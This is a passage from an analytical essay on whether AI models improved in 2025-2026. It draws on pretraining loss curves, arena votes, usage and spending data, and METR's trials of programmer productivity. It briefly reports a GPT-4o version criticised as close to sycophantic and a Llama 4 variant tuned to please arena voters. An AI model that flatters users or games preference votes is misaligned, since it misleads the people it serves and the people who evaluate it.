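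The gains of 2025 also depended on pretraining, because RL can only strengthen approaches that a model sometimes tries. Pachocki writes that OpenAI trained reasoning models because GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought. The same RL applied to GPT-3.5 would probably have achieved much less. Both GPT-4o's base model and the training that followed were necessary to produce o1, so there is no unique way to divide o1's 142.5 points between them. The 15.5-point difference measures only how much the later methods added to a base model of about that quality.

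### What GPT-4.5 showed about larger pretraining

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's main public attempt in 2025 to get a better model from larger pretraining, and it got a cool reception. The attempt succeeded as measured by pretraining loss, which was clearly lower than for OpenAI's other models. But loss fell less than half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4.

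Judging whether that was a poor return requires an estimate of the performance to expect from the compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates this in two ways. The first uses the usual relationship between pretraining compute and performance to predict performance at GPT-4.5's compute. The second starts from GPT-4 and adds the gain expected from the increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, effective compute grows 16-fold in two years even with no additional physical compute. The two methods gave very similar estimates.

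An estimate like this is only as accurate as the compute figure it uses, and outsiders don't know OpenAI's figure. They can estimate a model's size from its price and how fast it produces tokens, but both also depend on the company's hardware and profit margin.

OpenAI may have cared more about GPT-4.5's coding than its average performance. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. But GPT-4.5 is 4 points ahead of Claude 3.6 on the AECI. A larger base model could therefore be better on average and still be worse at the work customers were most willing to pay for.

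The comparison with o3 is also somewhat unfair to larger pretraining, because o3 had a chain of thought and GPT-4.5 did not. A fairer test would give both base models the same RL, but that would have been expensive. OpenAI charged five times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for o1. If that reflects the cost of running the two models, the same RL budget would buy a fifth as many attempts with GPT-4.5, and every long answer to a customer would cost five times as much.

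### Why developers paused

Pretraining losses were flat in 2025, perhaps because larger pretraining had stopped working, or perhaps because companies had found better uses for their chips. Transformer's October 2025 account favours the second explanation.

If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. You estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the beginning of the year. The run would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its computing power, and to run the experiments that show which training methods work. You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to use so much computing power on one run.

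The chips also had to be close together, because splitting a training run between data centres makes it less efficient. Transformer reports that only xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought large enough to hold a run of that size.

A company pays to pretrain a model once, but it pays to run the model for every answer, and a larger model generally costs more per token. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI had a strong reason to keep its base models small. A better training method can give a lower loss for the same money or the same loss for less money, but a chart of losses shows only the lower loss. Some of the flat stretch may therefore reflect progress in making training cheaper. If training becomes four times as efficient each year, as tmychow assumes, a developer could have matched GPT-4's loss with about a fifth of the compute when GPT-4o came out 14 months later.

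Scaling up RL, meanwhile, took little compute at first because companies had done so little of it. Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Doing ten times as much RL takes only another 9% of the pretraining compute. The next tenfold increase takes another 90%, and the one after that takes nine times the pretraining compute. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, the early ones yield far more per unit of compute, but a company can make them only once.

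That is roughly what happened between o1 and Grok 4, which xAI trained with RL on the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI researchers told Transformer that post-training probably couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, gave the same explanation for the pause, writing that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

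Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which fits this account. GPT-5 still scored about 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A company that could get such a gain with less pretraining had little reason to wait a year for the chips it needed to do more pretraining, especially when rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

Judging by Grok 4, scale alone would not have been enough anyway. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet it was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result while its rivals worked on better algorithms.

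What happened in 2026 mostly supports the view that pretraining had paused rather than ended, but the chip shortage now looks like a less complete explanation for the pause. You had expected no new run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Faisal reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶, under a tenth of that amount. Developers could evidently make substantial progress with better methods, without the enormous runs that people were waiting for in 2025. Those methods may have been even scarcer than chips.

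### Weaknesses of the loss figures

OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. Pachocki chose this set because the company relies on it most, but he concedes that predicting code would be a poor test of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Even for newer models, a developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code, without making the model better at anything else. And if the test code is recent, it may use libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

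Both problems would tend to make newer models look better than they are. They could exaggerate the 2026 drop in loss, but they strengthen the evidence for the flat stretch before it, because newer models barely improved even with these advantages.

The choice of tokens could have the opposite effect. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 950. Two models that predict the whole file equally well have the same total loss, say 913. The loss per token is then 0.913 for the model with the old tokenizer and 0.961 for the model with the new one, so the new model looks worse. A difference of this size could have hidden an improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o that was larger than GPT-4.5's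 lead over GPT-4o.

The remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

However, the tokenizer change can't explain why losses stayed flat after GPT-4o. It also shouldn't affect Kaplan's comparison, because all four of his OpenAI models came out with the change or after it.

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, goes further and suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text. The small sample is less of a problem than it would be if each model were tested on different text, because an unusually easy passage helps all the models.

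Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent models score well only because of a quirk in how OpenAI trains them. But it is a single result from a close partner, and Microsoft needed special access to the data to produce it.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some choices in code, such as the name of a variable, are partly arbitrary, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test removes almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, but he also expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

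This explanation is reasonable, but it could be applied to almost any slowdown, and it doesn't account for the one before 2026. OpenAI's pretraining losses have since fallen by about 0.14 from o3's level, so the models of 2025 had not reached the floor.

Losses from different companies usually can't be compared, because each company measures them on its own text and in its own units. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude to its most capable internal model and, like OpenAI's, falls over time. Faisal notes that the two curves can be compared only by shape, not height. OpenAI's flat stretch is therefore not evidence that every developer paused for as long. For Anthropic, the three Sonnet models show a pause of at least eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025.

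### Loss and capability in 2026

OpenAI's models improved on Epoch AI's index at a similar pace in late 2025 and early 2026. If capability simply followed loss, the index should have hardly moved in 2025 and then risen sharply in 2026. The score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 15 points a year, and then to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 18 points a year. The 90% intervals around the last two scores are 4 and 6 points wide, so the pace may not have changed at all.

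By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 Pro still scored 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4.5 had 14 months earlier. OpenAI reached its much lower losses only after GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July with a loss of around 0.82, but no model set a new record on the index between early June and the end of August.

The benefits of better pretraining may appear mainly in work harder than the index's tests. Pachocki's best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting solutions when it switched to the model at about 0.76. He thinks a similar change could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

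Mowshowitz accepts the story but questions whether the lower loss was the cause. Nearly everything about these models improves with time, so almost any two measures of them will be correlated. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance, and he doesn't know what models will be able to do at a loss of 0.7. A developer can therefore see from the loss that a base model has improved, but still has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

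OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research. Much of that work must have been under way in 2025, while the losses of the models it was releasing barely changed.

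## What users choose and what they pay for

Customers test a model on their own work, which no benchmark fully reproduces. If a new model is much better than the last one, we might expect more people to use it, stay with it, prefer its answers and pay for it. Companies publish figures on all of these, but price, habit and product design also affect them, sometimes more than capability does.

### Weekly users

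OpenAI counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as a weekly user (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026), so someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | — |
| Early August 2025, just before GPT-5 | 700 million | about 50 million a month |
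| October 2025 | 800 million | about 50 million a month |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million a month |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | about 20 million a month |

The first two figures come from a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) quoted. The next two come from The Keyword, and the last comes from Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

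ChatGPT reached a billion users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing The Information, reports that growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after the backlash against GPT-5 and as competition grew stronger. The table fits competition better than the backlash, because growth held up for the first two months after the launch, when users were angriest, and fell by more than half only after October. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. But the slowdown can't be dated precisely from these figures, because they are round numbers that OpenAI announced when it chose to.

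Most weekly users don't choose their model. OpenAI moved everyone to GPT-5 in August 2025, and a year later it made Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, the default for free accounts. The number of users can therefore grow for months without showing what anyone thinks of the best model.

### What people did when GPT-5 arrived

The day after the launch, Altman wrote that traffic on OpenAI's API had about doubled in 24 hours (9to5Mac, 2025). Other companies' programs use the models through the API. Developers usually pick a model by name, so API traffic is a better sign of interest in a new model than the number of ChatGPT users. But developers try out every major release, so one busy day doesn't show that they kept using this one.

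Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and that the share among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan rose from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fast Company (2025) saw the low starting figures as part of the reason OpenAI's expectations for GPT-5 were so far from the public's reaction. Most people had never used the kind of model that had improved most over the previous year.

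If about 98% of users paid nothing, as Wildeford estimated, only around 7% of all users were getting answers from a reasoning model on a given day, even after the launch. Most of the others were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's quick model, which was a much smaller change. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's router, which now sent some questions to the reasoning model without the user asking.

Users reacted most strongly to losing an older model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that these customers liked the model's warmth and style, and needed time to move creative work to GPT-5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in Fortune that one version of GPT-4o had been so agreeable that critics called it close to sycophantic. Customers wanted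 GPT-4o back even though GPT-5 scored 21 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a bigger gap than the whole frontier's gain in 2025.

By January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that this figure understates demand, because free users could not select the model. If 2 to 5% of users were paying, roughly 2 to 5% of the people who could choose GPT-4o still did. The number choosing GPT-4o may have fallen because OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, so the decline doesn't show that users had come to care more about capability.

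In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

### Blind votes and the arena score

Votes between anonymous answers, like those on LMArena (now called Arena), remove the effect of a brand name. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports, to find the set of scores that best explains all the votes together. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

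P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75, or 57%, of the votes. A 10-point lead means winning 51%, and a 200-point lead 76%.

The formula can also convert win rates into point leads. Labenz remembered GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 by 70 to 30, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63% of comparisons, a lead of roughly 50 to 90 points.

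An arena score shows how often people prefer a model, but not how much better its answers are. Suppose an old model and a new one both handle nine requests out of ten well and split those votes evenly, but the new model wins 90% of the votes on the tenth, which is hard. It wins 54% of votes overall, a lead of 28 points on the arena's scale. A model with no new abilities and a slightly more pleasant tone could win 57% of votes on every kind of request and get a higher score.

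*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of the site's comparisons and found several distortions. The best known is private testing, in which developers could enter unreleased variants anonymously, see the scores and publish only the best one. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

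The best of many scores is too high on average, because the winning variant probably had some luck with its votes. The size of this effect is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

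A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

But real variants differ in how well they please voters, and collecting more votes won't remove an advantage that comes from tone. This was the problem with the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for voters but did not release.

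Singh and colleagues also entered two copies of the same small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. A gap of several places on the leaderboard may therefore not reflect any real difference between models.

The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than a third. In an experiment, training a model partly on such data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, but did little to improve its results on other tests. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute,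 since many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

The rules have since become stricter. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers could still test several variants privately, but the score of a model tested before release stayed preliminary until enough new votes came in. A developer that wanted a score published before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one it would release. This should prevent another case like Llama 4, but developers can still train models to please voters.

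### Which models kept their users

Developers can use hundreds of models through OpenRouter, so they can easily switch to a new one. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers could see which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text. A program sorted a sample of about 0.25% of requests by subject.

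Reasoning models handled almost none of the tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end. Over the same period, programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half. The two trends are probably related. They also make token share a poor guide to what most people prefer, because programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens, while the average request has about 6,400. A model that programmers like can therefore gain a large share of tokens with few users.

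Token share is also related to price, but only weakly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and customers still used it more. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This figure comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut its prices.

To measure retention, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they first used it, then checked how many were active in later months. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model five months later. Groups that started later left much faster. For Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, no group stayed in large numbers.

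The study explains this by comparing models to Cinderella's slipper. Some customers have a job that no model can yet do well enough, and they try each new release on it. When one works, they build their systems around it and have little reason to leave. A group of customers that stays is therefore a sign that a model made something possible for the first time, and if no group stays, the model probably offered little that others didn't.

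This is plausible for Claude 4 Sonnet, but low retention has other causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most heavily used models on the service even though it had no loyal group. Users also leave a model when its developer releases the next one. Someone who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 would count as lost, although they were still Anthropic's customer and had left because the models were improving. If every release were a great advance and everyone upgraded at once, retention for each model would be close to zero. Data on whether departing users go to the successor, to a rival or back to an older model would be more informative.

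Aubakirova and colleagues report that OpenAI's share of programming use on the service rose from about 2% in July 2025 to about 8% in November, while Anthropic's stayed near 60%. Some programmers took up something OpenAI released in those months, most likely GPT-5 or one of its variants, but most kept using Claude. The paper doesn't discuss GPT-5's retention.

### What businesses paid for in 2026

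The most detailed public figures on business spending come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American companies. In October 2026, 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's share was also 40.6%, but Anthropic's was 16.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

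OpenAI's models improved a lot that year, so a company's share of customers can stay flat while its models improve quickly. These shares mainly reflect competition, and they count a company that pays $20 the same as one that pays millions. Surveys that ask a different question get very different results. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares Ramp's overall figure of 55.9% for September with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI.

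Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a strong model with few buyers. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* called it the best model ever to reach the market, but after a month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp concluded that the extra performance was not worth the price to most businesses. Sol cost half as much per token and scored almost as high on Artificial Analysis' index, so businesses had good reason to avoid Fable 5 however much it improved on older models.

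Businesses' preference for cheaper models has wavered. During August 2026, frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45%, according to Ramp data in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*. In October, the share going to Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra rose from 67.7% to 69.5%. The August and October figures are too far apart to belong to one series, but the latest movement was towards the expensive models.

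Total spending is even harder to interpret, because it can stay nearly flat while use grows if prices fall. Spending on tokens through Ramp jumped 42% in July 2026 and then grew only 1.5% over the next two months. In October, AI spending rose 1.65% while the average price per token fell 21%. If that price applies to all of the spending, businesses bought about 29% more tokens for nearly the same money.

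The figures also depend on very few customers. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a budget cut by one large customer can outweigh increased spending by thousands of small ones. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm.

Companies often report "run-rate" revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. A customer that spends $10 million on a one-month trial adds $120 million to the run rate. Alberto (2026) warns in *The State of AI, 2026* that much of this spending comes from companies trying coding agents seriously for the first time, and that some engineers ran agents only to climb internal rankings of AI use. Uber's staff had spent the company's entire AI budget for 2026 by April.

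Subscriptions, by contrast, can make revenue understate use. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that a $200 Claude plan allows up to $11,726 of Opus 5.5 use at API prices. A subscriber who goes from light to constant use, perhaps because the model has become much better, brings Anthropic no extra revenue.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*. Growth had slowed from 140% earlier in the year, but even the slower rate would multiply revenue fivefold in a year. Trial spending can't plausibly explain growth that large, so many customers must have found the models worth paying for. We can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from better models rather than better tools or sales.

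### The "good enough" argument

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, has given one reason why businesses might stop paying for better models. He argued on Y Combinator's interview show in November 2026 that a job needing an IQ of 120 benefits enormously as models go from 70 to 90 to 115, but gains little as they go from 120 to 150 (Freedom Bunker, *It’s Very Clear In The Data*, 2026). He thought accounting might be such a job. Ramp would gladly wait 10% longer for its own coding agent if it could pay half the price.

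The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose an old model handles 95% of someone's requests well and a new one handles 98%. The new model fails less than half as often, but if the person makes ten requests a week, it will do better on only about one request every three weeks. Even then, they will notice only if they know that the old model would have failed. Most users could easily miss a large gain, and a survey of their opinions would wrongly suggest that progress had stopped.

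The usual reply is that requests change as models improve. People don't ask a model to do a job they believe it can't do, so today's requests leave out most of what a better model would be useful for. Programming is the best example, since its growth on OpenRouter during 2025 was largely in long, complicated requests that earlier models handled badly. At Ramp, customer support's share of the AI spending that the company could assign to a department grew from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October.

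OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, individual ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This supports the reply only weakly, because the number of kinds of task a person has ever tried can't fall, and people would probably find more uses for ChatGPT over time even if the model never changed.

The customer-support figures also support the reply less than they seem to. Kharazian expects that work to go to fast, cheap models, so falling prices may be creating the new uses more than advances at the frontier are. Employees also apparently still start and supervise most of the work. If models were working on their own around the clock, weekends should account for a growing share of use, but at Ramp, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card payments.

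Both sides may be right about different jobs. Once a model does a job well enough, further improvement adds little for that job, but other jobs have to wait for a more capable model. Demand for better models would then come in bursts. Glyman acknowledges this possibility, saying that new models might restart the growth in spending and that the present may be only a "local maxima".

### What a modest generation would look like

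Adoption data would be good evidence that a new model is only a modest improvement if they came from people who knew the previous model well, could use either one at a similar price, and had several months to find new uses. If the new model were only slightly better, many of these people would stay with the old one or go back to it. In blind votes on hard requests, the new model would win only a little more than half the time. Customers would not pay extra for it even when no rival offered anything similar, and they would keep using it for the same kinds of work. Any one of these signs alone would be weak evidence, since price, tone or a strong competitor could explain it.

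Fable 5's slow start doesn't meet this standard, because its price was too high and Sol was too close a substitute. The GPT-5 data don't meet it either. The people who demanded GPT-4o back mostly cared about its manner, and OpenAI gained programmers on OpenRouter in the months after GPT-5 launched. None of the figures track people who had used o3 every day, whose behaviour would show whether GPT-5 was a modest step at the frontier.

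Llama 4 Maverick comes closest. It did not keep a large group of users on OpenRouter, and the released version lost to older models in blind votes. Price probably doesn't explain this, since anyone could download the model for free.

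## Whether better scores meant more useful work

Gary Marcus said that few companies found the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. The most direct test of this claim would give the same people similar tasks, randomly assign each task to a 2024 or 2025 model, and compare the finished work. The main studies of programmers, the best-measured group of users, instead compared work done with AI to work done without it, or tracked people's output as they adopted AI. If similar people did similar work at two different dates, such studies can still show whether models became more useful.

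### A randomised trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

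The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing reported bugs. The tasks took about two hours each on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut it by nearly 40%.

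Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them little, and they overestimated how useful it would be. The models performed poorly on such large codebases, lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules, and were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

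Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and 3.7 came out in February 2025, so the trial gives a starting point for 2025 and doesn't measure the year's progress. It shows that a model can do well on programming benchmarks and still slow an expert down. It also weakens both Marcus's evidence and his opponents'. If people who had just done the work misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points, then what companies say about a model's usefulness, good or bad, is weak evidence.

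Comparing trials with different designs doesn't show whether newer models are more useful either. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three large companies, with 4,867 developers in all, and found that those with a code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. That tool was older and much less capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its better result isn't evidence that AI got worse, because the participants were different and Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, whereas METR measured the time spent on tasks that developers had chosen beforehand.

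### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

One participant in METR's trial, who works on the website LessWrong, wrote afterwards in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed far less guidance than the models he had started with. He could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that it still did. The trial had just discredited this kind of impression, so his needed testing.

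METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who used the latest tools.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By these estimates, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in the first trial and 82 minutes in the second, for developers who returned from the first. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it's probably not chance. But better models may not explain all of it, because developers had also begun using agents such as Claude Code, and many had more practice.

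METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more of them refuse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

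Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of more than half. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial will record a saving of only 5%.

Agents also made time hard to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

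METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, but calls them only very weak evidence of how large the increase was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more firmly that newer models appear to cause "material acceleration". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and reaches 20% with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

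The refusals are evidence that developers valued AI, though not necessarily that it saved them time. In the first trial, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and people may prefer easier work even when it takes longer.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

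### Solutions that pass the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if the changed code passes automated tests. In a real project, a programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

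Maintainers don't always agree about which changes are good enough to merge. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark.

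Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. Each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. OpenAI has pointed out that automatic tests may also reject good solutions, because the tests were written to check one particular fix. METR looked for this on 27 issues and found it on only one.

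The gap lowers every model's score, but it doesn't necessarily change the relative improvement between models. Suppose maintainers accept half of the passing solutions from every model. If a new model doubles the benchmark score from 30% to 60%, the share that maintainers would merge also doubles, from 15% to 30%. But the gain in percentage points is half as large, 15 instead of 30.

METR found that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work, but this arithmetic could explain much of the difference. The finding also depends on which models are included. When only models that were the best available at release are counted, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

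The benchmark was less reliable for judging single releases. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work because most of the extra solutions failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but its code quality was clearly better. The automatic score therefore exaggerated the gain from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and probably understated the gain from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, about as many as the best Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

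### Tests built from paid work

Programming is unusual in having so many automatic tests. For other office work, researchers have built benchmarks from tasks that people do for a living. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or multimedia |
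| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | An AI checks a list of required facts | People compare the result with a professional's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

OpenAI built GDPval with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience. A model's score is the share of tasks on which experts rate its work at least as good as the human version. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that frontier models were improving at a roughly steady rate. The best model in their study scored just under 50%, and Margondai and colleagues say scores roughly tripled from the 2024 models to the 2025 models. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with wins on 60% of tasks and ties on 14%.

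This is some of the best evidence against Marcus's claim, because the tasks resemble real jobs and experts judged the results. But each task comes with all the files and instructions it needs, so the model doesn't have to find out what a client wants. OpenAI was also grading its own models. Margondai and colleagues note that the popular claim that AI does these tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper leaves out the time people spend specifying and checking the work.

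AI progress in 2025 looks very different when measured by the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It tests AI on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animating a product or drawing a floor plan. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

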